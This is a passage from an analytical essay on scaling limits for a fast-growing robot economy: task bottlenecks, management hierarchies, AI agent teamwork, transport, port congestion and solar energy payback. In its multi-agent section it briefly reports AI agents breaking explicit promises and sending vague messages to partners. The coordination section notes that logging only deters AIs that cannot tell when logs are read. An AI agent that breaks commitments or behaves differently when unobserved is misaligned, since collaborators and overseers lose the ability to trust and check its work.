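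Far more energy is available in space. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, energy use could double 13 times from today's level before it matched all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and 44 times before it matched the Sun's entire output. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company.) After that, the economy would have to spread to other stars, and the speed of light would limit its growth. If the energy available rises with the volume of space the economy occupies, an economy that doubles every year would have to expand faster than light once it reached about 4.3 light years from the Sun, roughly the distance to the nearest star.

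## Whether the hardest tasks are left until last

A constant doubling time also requires machines that can do every task growth depends on. Firms have started by automating the tasks that suit machines best. If a few of the remaining tasks still need people, those tasks could slow all the others. The work might also get harder as industry expands onto worse sites.

### Why welding came before wiring

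A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Industrial robots have long been stronger and more precise than people but, as Binder notes, they could neither see nor think. Engineers therefore had to program every movement, at great expense. A factory can recover that expense if it repeats the movement often enough. If programming one weld costs $50,000 and the factory makes 200,000 identical cars, the program adds 25 cents to the cost of each car. But an electrician rewires an old house once, and the next has pipes and beams in different places, so a robot would need a new program for each house.

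Car plants gave spot-welding and spray-painting to robots early, but fitting cables in cars has stayed mostly manual, as has sewing clothes. Cloth and cable bend when a gripper picks them up, so the right next movement depends on how they fall. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) list rewiring a renovated building among the tasks that people will probably keep for at least several decades.

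The easiest tasks for a machine are often hard for a person, a pattern called *Moravec's paradox*. Evolution shaped human sight, balance and hands over millions of years, but it did not prepare people to invert matrices. Jones and Tonetti infer from this pattern that firms usually begin by automating tasks at which people are slow and expensive. The remaining tasks would then each take relatively little human labour, which would make them less of an obstacle than their number suggests.

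Several of these tasks may be difficult for the same reason, which is that software cannot yet control the machines well enough. Operators have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater and perform surgery. Machines could therefore do skilled physical work long before software could control them, and better software might make many tasks automatable at once. Binder reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Folding laundry is an advance because it requires handling limp cloth. But he gives no speeds or failure rates, and folding a towel is much easier than wiring a half-built factory.

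For a longer record, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines did in past decades. ChatGPT estimated that the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means that each year machines took over a little under 2% of the tasks people still did. These estimates are shaky, and one of their main results depends on them. Jones and Tonetti find that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated.

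### How one slow task limits the rest

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had become brittle in the cold. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer to build a model in which one weak part can spoil a whole product, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Economists now call such parts *weak links*. For example, a factory without motors can't make a useful robot, however many arms and cameras it has in stock.

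The usual formula for output from many equally important tasks is

output = (average of x^r)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ

where x is the amount done of each task and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below one, the tasks are *complements*, which means that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. As σ approaches zero, output falls to the level of the scarcest task.

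At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so output is 1 divided by the average of 1/x, where x is the number of times a day each task is done. If twenty tasks are each done once a day, output is 1. If machines then do nineteen of them ten times a day while people still do the last one once, the average of 1/x is (19 × 0.1 + 1) ÷ 20, or 0.145, and output rises to 6.9. If machines do the nineteen tasks a thousand times a day, output rises only to 19.6, and no number of machines can raise it above 20.

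This calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. In Asterisk's debate, the economist Matt Clancy compares the economy to an assembly line, where the slowest job sets the pace if workers can do only their own jobs. If they can retrain, displaced workers can help with the jobs that remain. When only one task in twenty is left, it gets 20 times as many workers, and output rises by a further factor of 20.

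The table shows how far output can grow if machines do 19 of every 20 tasks without limit. The left-hand results use Jones and Tonetti's formula, (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)), where f is the share of tasks that still need people. The right-hand results use Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, which simplifies to (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity between tasks | Workers stay in their old jobs | All workers move to the last task |
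|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1× | 20× |
| 0.3 | 3.6× | 72× |
| 0.5 | 20× | 400× |

Erdil and Besiroglu warn against relying too heavily on such figures, because machines never have unlimited capacity and nobody knows what share of tasks will resist automation.

### The same example, read two ways

Binder finds the twentyfold figure reassuring because it allows just over four doublings, and he expects someone to have automated the last task by then. The figure comes from the strictest case in the table, so a higher elasticity would allow more growth.

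Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which 5% of tasks always need people. They stress that output stays finite and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They assume a rate of 0.5% a year, at which output per person would take 139 years to double. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late.

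In preliminary forecasts by Jones and Tonetti, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines keep improving at the pace typical of US business. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. They point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. An input's share falls like this when it becomes cheap but cannot replace scarce inputs. At an elasticity of 0.3, giving machines unlimited capacity in tasks that now account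 for a third of GDP would raise output by less than a fifth if nothing else changed.

But the table shows that a low elasticity alone does not undermine Binder's argument if workers can move between tasks. They would have to move very quickly, though. In the strictest case, the last task employs 5% of workers at the start, 10% after one doubling, then 20%, 40% and 80%. If the economy doubles every year, 40% of the workforce has to change jobs in the fourth year. An accountant can learn to carry bricks within days, but training as an electrician usually takes years. A robot economy that starts at a thousandth of today's industry would have ten more doublings before the problem arose, because at first it would need very few people.

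Retraining does not explain the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, since their growth model also lets workers move freely. The main disagreement is about how soon machines can do the last tasks. Binder needs automation to go much faster than its historical pace of about 2% a year. At that pace, machines would take over only about 8% of the remaining human tasks during his four doublings.

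In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models this kind of incentive. In its model, when tasks are complements, firms put more capital into those for which machines have little data, and the automated share keeps rising. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

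Clancy replies that the incentive is old. Wages rose throughout the twentieth century and firms spent more and more on research, yet US growth stayed near 2% a year. Tamay Besiroglu, his debate opponent, answers that earlier inventions each automated a small part of production and often required expensive changes elsewhere, while an AI with general abilities could take over many tasks at once. Welding robots and folding machines fit his description of earlier inventions. Whether general AI will be different is a question about technology that can't be settled with growth models. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* accepts this, treating forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation won't happen.

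The two sides also have different economies in mind, and the share of tasks that resists automation could be much smaller in robot-making than in the US economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti's other examples of tasks that are hard to automate include comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. A robot economy can double without any of these. It does need electrical work, but mostly in new buildings, which engineers can design so that robots can wire them.

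### When hard tasks lengthen the doubling time

A fixed share of hard tasks slows growth but does not make each doubling take longer than the last. Suppose machines can do every task, but 5% of tasks need ten times as much equipment as the others. The economy then needs 45% more equipment for the same output, and a doubling that would have taken 12 months takes just over 17. Every later doubling takes the same time, because the economy has to build the extra equipment in the same proportion each time.

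Doubling times lengthen if the share of hard tasks grows. If that share rises from 5% to 10% over ten doublings, equipment per unit of output rises from 1.45 to 1.9 times what an economy with only easy tasks would need. The growth rate falls by 24%, which gives a scale exponent of about −0.04.

Tasks that only people can do have a different effect, because they make human labour a fixed factor, like land. In Binder's example, growth slows abruptly after four doublings. With a higher elasticity, the slowdown starts earlier and is more gradual. In both cases, the early doublings would show little sign of the slowdown to come.

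The order in which tasks are automated does not itself lengthen doubling times. Growth tends to speed up while machines are taking over more tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, it speeds up for at least the next 50 years, even in the version where some tasks always need people. Besiroglu says that automating a final bottleneck would cause a spurt of growth, because all the machine capacity the bottleneck had left idle could then be used.

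### Whether expansion makes the average task harder

A growing economy might still add harder tasks. Miners move to poorer ore, builders move from flat desert to steep or crowded ground, and engineers have to fit new plants around old ones.

Processing poorer ore mostly takes more of the same work. The mill needs more crushers, but the crushing is no harder to automate. The estimated exponent of −0.01 for metals and minerals already includes this extra equipment.

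Awkward sites can require more planning and more varied movements, but the effect on growth is small if machines can do the work. Needing ten times as many robots and computers would slow growth from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, as much as the tenfold rise in their cost that Binder tested. If the average task became that much harder over ten doublings, the exponent would be about −0.08. This assumption is pessimistic because it applies to every task in the economy, not just those on awkward sites.

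Expansion also makes some tasks easier to automate, because rare jobs become common. Suppose a repair comes up 100 times a year, and programming a robot to do it costs $50,000. Spread over one year's repairs, the program costs $500 per repair, so a firm may prefer to send a technician. After ten doublings, the repair comes up about 100,000 times a year, and the program costs about 50 cents per repair.

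Fast growth keeps equipment young. If the stock of machines doubles every year, only about 3% of it is more than five years old, so few plants have decades of undocumented alterations. If the stock doubles every three years, about 31% is more than five years old, and difficult repairs would take up more of the work. A slowdown that began for some other reason could therefore make the average task harder.

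## Coordination in very large organizations

Even if machines can do every task, something has to decide which tasks to do, where and in what order. When the coastal district doubles, its managers have twice as many trucks to schedule and breakdowns to handle. Returns stay constant only if each factory needs no more management in a large economy than in a small one. The history of large companies gives some reason to doubt this.

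### Why firms stop growing

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that companies exist, even though prices can coordinate production, because using a market costs something. A robot plant that buys its motors has to find a supplier, bargain over the price and enforce the contract. If these steps add $5 to the cost of each motor, and running a motor department would add $3, the plant should make its own.

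Coase expected that as a firm added departments, its overhead would rise and its overloaded managers would make more mistakes, according to AcaWiki's summary of *The Nature of the Firm*. Once managing another activity costs as much as buying it from outside, the firm has no reason to take it on.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives a different reason why one organization would struggle to run everything. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot have this knowledge, and a distant planner usually doesn't. Prices let these people act on it without reporting it to anyone. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

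### What each layer of management loses

Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) quantifies a disadvantage of large firms. In its model, instructions pass down through layers of managers, and each layer carries out only part of what the layer above intended, because some instructions get garbled and some managers follow their own interests.

Suppose each manager has seven subordinates and each layer keeps 90% of the intent. A boss with seven workers gets 90% of the ideal output per worker. With 49 workers and one layer of managers in between, the figure is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With 343 workers it is 73%. In general,

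output per worker = N^(ln c / ln m)

where N is the number of workers at the bottom, m is the number of subordinates per manager and c is the share of intent that each layer keeps. Growing sevenfold takes 2.8 doublings and costs 10% of output per worker, so each doubling costs just under 4%. The exponent is −0.054.

The loss comes from workers doing the wrong things. Bureaucracy in the usual sense adds almost nothing to it, because the hierarchy has about one manager for every six workers however tall it gets.

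If a whole robot economy were one such firm, with machines as its workers, output per machine would fall by 31% over ten doublings. Without wear, an initial doubling time of one year would lengthen to about 17 months. The table shows how much this depends on the two assumptions.

| Intent kept per layer | 7 subordinates | 20 subordinates | 100 subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
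| 90% | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 99% | −0.005 | −0.003 | −0.002 |

The 90% figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, and economists disagree about whether the losses have to occur at all. Calvo and colleagues show that the height of a hierarchy doesn't limit a firm's size if workers can't tell when they are being checked. Workers who know the inspection times can slack off in between. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) are more pessimistic in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Unlike Williamson, they let the quality of communication change over time, and they conjecture from simulations that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable.

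### Large companies and the Soviet Union

Walmart employs about 2.1 million people. If each manager has seven subordinates and 90% of intent is kept at each layer, Williamson's formula implies that its staff carry out less than half of what head office wants. Yet Walmart competes very successfully with small shops. It may lose much less than 10% per layer because it runs thousands of similar stores in much the same way, or bulk buying may more than make up for the loss. Copying a standard store is the closest thing in today's economy to what a robot economy would do.

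Broader evidence on firm size is hard to interpret. Large firms are usually more productive than small ones in the same industry, but productive firms also tend to become large, so the comparison doesn't show how growth affects productivity. In 1931, Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's expected growth rate does not depend on its size. Later studies found this roughly true of large firms, though young and small firms that survive grow faster. If Gibrat's rule held exactly, the scale exponent would be zero. But a firm's growth also depends on how many customers it can find, so the rule is weak evidence about how size affects the cost of managing a firm.

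Management quality affects productivity. In an experiment in India, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen textile plants several months of free management consulting, and productivity rose by about 17% in the first year. If productivity falls by just under 4% each time a firm doubles in size, a 17% gain would offset about four doublings. Further growth would then take productivity below its original level, unless managers kept improving.

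The Soviet Union came closer than any company to running an industrial economy as a single organization. By Western estimates, its growth slowed from 5–6% a year in the 1950s to about 2% in the early 1980s. The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer attribute most of the slowdown to the capital stock growing much faster than the workforce, because Soviet industry could not easily replace workers with machines. A robot economy makes its own workers, so it would not slow down for the same reason. If Easterly and Fischer are right, the Soviet slowdown is not strong evidence that coordination gets harder with size.

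Soviet central planning suffered from inaccurate reports. Factory managers knew that a good year would bring a higher target the next year, so they understated what they could produce and hoarded materials. This left planners with bad data, which faster computers alone wouldn't have fixed. The Soviet Union never tested whether central planning would work if every machine reported accurately.

### Managers that can be copied

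AI might remove many of these costs. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people pay too much attention to how clever individual AIs will be. He thinks AIs' main advantages will be collective, because they are digital and so "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed".

A company could put a copy of its best AI plant manager in every plant. Instructions would lose less information as they passed down the hierarchy if the sender and the receiver were the same model and could read the same records. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) identifies shared long-term memory as a source of economies of scale with no exact human equivalent. Copies also have no careers to protect, and a company can log everything they do. Such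 logging comes close to the unpredictable checking in Calvo's result, as long as the AIs can't work out when anyone reads the logs.

Hayek's objection would be weaker too. A robot can report the state of its brakes every second, whereas a foreman often can't put what he knows into words. The number of computers available to read the reports would also grow with the number of robots. And planning gets harder mainly with the variety of goods and sites, not with the quantity, so two identical districts need little more planning than one.

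If an AI manager could direct 100 subordinates and each layer kept 99% of the intent, Williamson's exponent would be a negligible −0.002. But this wouldn't necessarily lead to giant firms. Coase observed that the telephone made it cheaper both to manage a company and to use the market, so it could make firms larger or smaller. The same is true of AI. For the doubling time, it matters only that coordination gets cheaper, whether within firms or through markets.

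### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how well AI agents work together, mostly on software. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents two features to add to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. Pairs succeeded less often than a single agent building both features. They sent vague or late messages, broke explicit promises and misjudged what their partner was doing. Exchanging messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. The agents coordinated poorly even though both ran on the same model and had nothing to gain from misleading each other.

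Better tools helped a lot. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a manager agent divide a programming job among several engineer agents that worked on one shared set of files. If a file changed after an engineer read it but before the engineer saved its own work, the system rejected the edit and showed the engineer the new version. As the maximum number of engineers rose from two to eight, the share of tests passed rose from 38% to 70%, but the cost rose from $199 to $429, so tests passed per dollar fell by about 15%. Engineers that worked on separate copies and merged them at the end often did worse than a single agent.

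How well a team performs also depends on the kind of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents that had the same total computing budget. Teams did much better at financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. They did much worse at planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A team's total number of turns rose with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents. If that continued for ten doublings, each agent would need about 150 times as many turns. But the formula comes from very small teams with different structures, so it is weak evidence about large organizations.

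More recent models do better in teams. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, asked teams running on GPT-5.6 to recreate programs from their behaviour alone. Teams outperformed a single agent, at three to seven times the cost. Adding planners kept helping up to 16, the largest number tested, because each brought back new information about the program. Adding coders beyond four did not help, because they split the code into more pieces that the lead agent had to fit together. Letting the agents message each other while they worked did not improve the results.

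Other tests found that teams can be too large. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy on exam questions peaked at around four agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) measured how many tokens (the units of text that language models read and write) each agent used while building web applications. Teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, but the test didn't measure the quality of the work.

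Copies can also be redundant. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) calculate how many independent opinions a team is worth. If r measures how strongly its members' answers agree, N agents are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.85, thirty agents are worth 1.2. In their experiments, where agents debated and most of the models were small, adding copies barely helped, and only mixing different models raised the limit. Redundancy is a problem for research or for diagnosing a strange fault. It matters less for running a thousand identical factories, where the owner mostly wants agreement, although a mistake in one would then probably occur in all of them.

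| Test | Job | Team size | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Six kinds of task, equal computing budgets | Mostly up to 4, some up to 9 | +81% to −70% compared with one agent; average −0.3% |
| Khatua and colleagues | Two overlapping software features | 2 | Success about 30% lower on average, 50% lower for leading models |
| Liu and colleagues | Rebuilding software libraries | 2 to 8 engineers | Average pass rate up from 71% to 87%, against 66% for one agent |
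| *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* | Algebra exam questions | 2 to 8 | 61% correct with 2, 73% with 4, 65% with 8 |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Exam questions and maths problems | Up to 30 | Debating teams worth 1.2 to 1.8 independent agents |
| Wu and colleagues | Web applications | 1 to 32 | Tokens per agent lowest near 8, then rising |
| Samway and colleagues | Recreating programs | 2 to 16 planners | Score 3.2% above one agent with 2, 7.1% above with 16 |

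These results count against the idea that copying an AI makes coordination effortless. But they mostly measure diminishing returns, because the job stays the same size while the team grows. A robot economy that doubles its managers also doubles the number of factories they manage. A test closer to that situation would be whether 16 agents can finish a project eight times as large as one that suits two agents, at eight times the cost. Liu and colleagues found limited evidence that larger jobs can use more agents. Going from four engineers to eight helped mainly with libraries that had thousands of tests, and the manager gave simple libraries only two engineers even when eight were available.

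### More firms instead of larger ones

A robot economy can grow by adding firms rather than enlarging them. If a thousand firms become two thousand of the same size, no firm adds a layer of management, so Williamson's loss doesn't increase. Coase's theory predicts that owners would choose this whenever large firms became too wasteful. An exponent of −0.05 therefore overstates the loss for the whole economy unless the cost of transactions between firms rises just as fast.

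A smelter doesn't need a contract with every other firm, even though the number of possible pairs rises from 45 among ten firms to almost 500,000 among a thousand. If a new district is a copy of an old one, its smelter needs about as many suppliers as the old smelter did and can reuse the same contracts. A million buyers can also use a single copper price as easily as a thousand can.

Coordination costs per firm rise if growth brings more variety, because buyers have more products to compare and suppliers have more specifications to meet. Firms also have to agree on standards for such things as connectors, software and safety, and changing a standard gets harder as more equipment depends on it. Fast growth makes changing standards easier in one respect, because most equipment is then only a few years old.

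History suggests that dealings within and between firms can absorb a growing share of resources. The economists John Wallis and Douglass North estimated that the cost of making and managing transactions, including the work of lawyers, salespeople, clerks and managers, rose from about a quarter of US output in 1870 to about half in 1970. Output grew roughly 30-fold over that century, or five doublings, so the share left for everything else fell by about 8% per doubling. If growth in size caused all of this fall and the extra spending on transactions brought no benefit, the exponent would be −0.12. That is much too pessimistic, because trade between specialised firms was one of the reasons output per person grew so much.

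Most of this work was also office work, which AI agents would do in a robot economy. More of it would mostly require more computing, which is a small part of what the economy has to build. If harder coordination raised the robots and computing needed per unit of output by 10% with every doubling, interpolation between Binder's runs suggests that the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.70 per year over ten doublings, an exponent of about −0.02. Bad decisions could waste more resources than the computing used to make them, since a smelter built in the wrong place ties up far more capital than the computers used to choose the site.

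## Transport distances and congestion

A robot economy has to move ore to smelters and steel to machine shops, however well managers choose their sites. An economy twice the size has to move twice as many tonnes, but this lengthens the doubling time only if each tonne also travels further or waits longer.

### Spreading outward or copying clusters

Suppose the coastal district spreads outward at constant density. Each doubling of industry doubles the area, so the typical haul grows by a factor of the square root of two, or about 41%. After ten doublings, hauls are 32 times as long. The owners could instead build more self-contained districts further down the coast, and trucks in each would drive no further than before.

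The effect depends on freight's share of costs. *From Ports to Prices* (Jiao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that shipping and insurance cost about 4% of the value of US consumer-goods imports before the pandemic and about 5% during it. The table starts from a 5% share. It assumes that freight costs rise in proportion to distance and that the growth rate falls in proportion to the rise in total costs.

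| Doublings | Length of haul | Growth rate if all freight travels further | If a fifth of it does | If none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4× | 98% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 5.7× | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| 10 | 32× | 39% | 76% | 100% |

Over ten doublings, the scale exponent is about −0.14 if the economy spreads outward, −0.04 if four fifths of its freight stays within clusters, and zero if all of it does. Most of the slowdown in the outward case comes late. The exponent starts at −0.025 and reaches about −0.3 by the tenth doubling, when freight makes up 63% of all costs.

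Owners would switch to more efficient transport long before that. Electric rail uses about a quarter as much energy per tonne-kilometre as a truck, and a bulk carrier uses about an eighth. If costs fell as much as energy use, switching from trucks to rail would offset nearly four doublings of outward growth. The size of the Earth also limits the effect. No two places are more than about 20,000 km apart, so an average haul that is already 1,000 km cannot become 32 times longer.

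A cluster can be self-contained only if its inputs are nearby. Sand, clay, building stone and sunlight are available almost everywhere. Iron and aluminium are common in ordinary rock, but rich ores are uncommon, so each cluster would have to either import rich ore or process poor ore. Copper, nickel and dysprosium would have to come from a few regions.

Most of the scarce materials account for little of the weight that has to be moved. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4: Cheap Power*, Binder's study of how fast solar power could multiply, lists how much of nine elements a worldwide solar system would need. Iron makes up about 84% of the total weight and copper less than 3%. Chips weigh so little for their value that one plant could supply many clusters by air. It is therefore more plausible to assume that a fifth of freight travels further than that all of it does, though no study has measured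 the share for a robot economy.

### Why queues grow suddenly

Congestion can slow deliveries even when distances stay the same. For a port with one berth, where ships arrive at random and unloading times vary randomly, the standard queueing formula is

average wait = average service time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the fraction of the time that the berth is busy. At 50% use, a ship waits one service time on average. At 80% it waits four, and at 95% it waits nineteen. If unloading takes a day, the last of these ships spends nearly three weeks at anchor. The wait grows so fast because the port needs idle time to clear the queues that form when several ships arrive together.

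In an economy that doubles every year, a port operating at 80% of capacity would reach 95% in three months and full capacity within four. If trade grew by 3% a year, reaching 95% would take nearly six years, which is long enough to build another berth.

When arrivals exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing. Suppose a port can handle ten ships a day and receives eight, and then traffic doubles to sixteen before the port can expand. The queue then grows by six ships a day. After a month, 180 ships are waiting, and a new arrival waits 18 days. Queues of trains waiting for a stretch of single track behave in much the same way.

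If capacity keeps up with traffic, growth makes queues shorter. Ten berths that share one queue have an average wait of only 0.2 service times at 80% use and 1.7 at 95%, because a ship can take whichever berth comes free. *Investment in Infrastructure and Trade* (Brancaccio, Kalouptsidi and Papageorgiou, 2025) combines this kind of model with data on dry bulk ships, which carry goods such as grain and ore. They find that a planner would spread investment across the United States to keep journeys short but concentrate it in one large port within each region. A robot economy could likewise copy whole regions, each with a large port.

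### The port delays of 2021 and 2022

The pandemic overloaded many ports. *Rigidities in Transportation and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Brancaccio, Kalouptsidi and Papageorgiou, 2025) estimates how close the 50 largest US ports were to capacity, and finds they were much closer in 2021–22 than in 2019. Port congestion rose by 45% in 2021 and shipping prices more than doubled.

Jiao and colleagues report that the average time from a ship's last foreign port to its departure from a US West Coast port rose from about 400 hours to about 700 in early 2022, then returned to normal by 2023. They compare products that usually enter through different ports and estimate that a 100-hour delay adds about half a percentage point to consumer goods inflation after five months. A simpler calculation gives 1.2 points. The average delay across all US ports peaked at nearly 200 hours, so these estimates imply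 one to two and a half points of inflation. Goods prices excluding cars were rising by up to 15% a year at the time.

*Supply Chains and Port Congestion Around the World* (Komaromi, Cerdeiro and Liu, 2022) finds that by December 2021 the average voyage worldwide took over 1.5 days longer than before the pandemic, an increase of about 25%. Ships spent two thirds of the extra time waiting outside ports. Too much trade was only part of the problem, since many ports had longer delays while handling less cargo than before. Those delays were probably caused by labour shortages, weak infrastructure and backlogs from Covid restrictions, some of which robots would avoid.

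The episode shows how badly a transport system can cope with a shock, but it is weak evidence that congestion gets worse with size. The delays were also short compared with a one-year doubling time. An economy that doubles every year grows by only about 2.4% in 300 hours, so a delay of that length at sea would cost it about 2.4% of the value of the delayed materials. The loss could be far larger if missing parts left whole factories idle.

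Shortages of ships can last longer. Brancaccio and colleagues note that a ship takes at least two years to build, and that this time almost doubled during the 2006 boom. Shipping companies in an economy that doubles every year would have to order enough ships for four times the current traffic, or more if shipyards had a backlog. Having too many ships is also a risk. When the 2008 recession began, shipyards were still due to deliver new bulk carriers equal to 70% of the existing fleet by 2012.

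### Roads that fill as fast as builders add them

New roads attract new traffic. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) studied interstate highways in 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Governments might build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, Duranton and Turner predicted each area's highways from a 1947 highway plan, railway lines in 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. They found that 10% more lane-kilometres caused 10.3% more driving overall and 10 to 20% more truck traffic.

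The extra traffic came from residents driving more, businesses shipping more goods and people moving to the area. Little of it shifted from other roads. Better public transport did not reduce traffic.

The new lanes do carry more goods and people, so this result does not mean that road-building is pointless, as is sometimes claimed. If traffic grows in proportion to roads, each lane is as busy as before, which is consistent with constant returns. However, Duranton and Turner's preferred estimates imply that doubling both an area's highways and its population raises traffic about 2.5-fold, making each lane about 25% busier. That added congestion would be a disadvantage of size, on top of the other problems of urban crowding.

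It probably overstates the problem for a robot economy. Trucks made up only about an eighth of traffic on these highways, and robots could stay at their workplaces instead of commuting. Road owners could also charge for use at busy times. On a free road, each driver ignores the delay they cause others, so traffic tends to grow until congestion puts people off.

### How quickly solar power could pay back its energy

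A solar farm's *energy payback time* is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited growth, the stock of panels could not grow faster than 0.1 per day, so it would take at least seven days to double.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder asks how short this time could be for a system designed to multiply quickly. His panels are thin plastic sheets with two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals, stapled to the ground. Aluminium lines carry the power, and batteries that rust and un-rust iron store it overnight. Everything is designed to last one year instead of 25, because most equipment in a rapidly growing economy would be new anyway. Including storage and 1,000 km of power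 lines, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it, so it generates that amount about 35 times during its life.

In Lemoine's (2025) model in *Energy and Growth*, growth can continue over the long run only if the energy returned for each unit invested stays above a threshold. Only a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels, can sustain growth. One way to do this is for robots to make the panels, and for robots and energy to be used to make more robots.

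Distance has a large effect on Binder's result. With storage, the payback time is 4.3 days if the power is used on site, 7.2 days at 500 km and 28.4 days at 3,000 km. Batteries take energy to make, but they let a power line carry a steady current instead of a midday peak, so the line needs less metal. Beyond a distance somewhere between 500 and 1,000 km, the system with batteries has a shorter payback time than the one without.

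Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories that make the system, and the delays in building those factories and processing materials. These delays matter because anything invested early could have multiplied elsewhere in the meantime, as with mines that take years to open.

| Design | Energy payback (days) | Shortest doubling time with factories (days) | With factories and delays (days) |
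|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

If an economy went from local power to 1,000 km transmission lines over ten doublings, the bound on its doubling time would lengthen from 10 days to 16, which gives a scale exponent of about −0.06. Clusters with their own solar panels would avoid this increase.

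These figures assume that materials move instantly between steps. Binder also tests a fixed delay at every link in the supply chain for loading, storage and travel. Most of the energy passes through two or three links before a panel is in place, so ten days per link adds 20 to 30 days in all. Even a few days per link add up to more than the day or two of processing. But with twelve days per link, all four designs could still double in about ten days to a month.

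The study estimates an upper limit on how fast energy production can grow, but does not forecast growth for the whole economy. It leaves out the long supply chains behind robots, chips and vehicles, which Binder thinks might be slower to expand. In his model of today's industry, making energy free raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, so the economy would still take over five months to double.

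The design also depends on technology that nobody has used at scale. Manufacturers would have to mass-produce the perovskite cells, and the battery's catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, between two and three doublings above today's energy use, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

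Binder also relied on Claude's estimates for the size and construction time of the factories. The most generous estimate is that transport needs about a nineteenth as much equipment per unit of energy used as US trucking does today. He attributes this to running vehicles around the clock, but a truck that now works 50 hours a week could work at most 3.4 times as long. With factories and transport as they are now, the bound for the 1,000 km system with storage is 32 days instead of 13, excluding construction and supply delays.

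### Costs of size and costs of speed

Longer hauls and crowded sea lanes result from the economy's size, so they would remain even if it stopped growing. Queues at ports that have not expanded in time result mostly from the speed of growth, as do waiting lists for grid connections. Like construction lags, these queues slow every doubling equally unless they get longer.

Time in transit also adds more to the cost of goods when growth is fast. Thirty days at sea adds about 0.25% to the effective cost of an input if the economy grows by 3% a year, about 6% if it doubles every year, and about 270% if it doubles every 16 days. Transport delays therefore do more to keep doubling times from falling to weeks than to lengthen a doubling time of a year.

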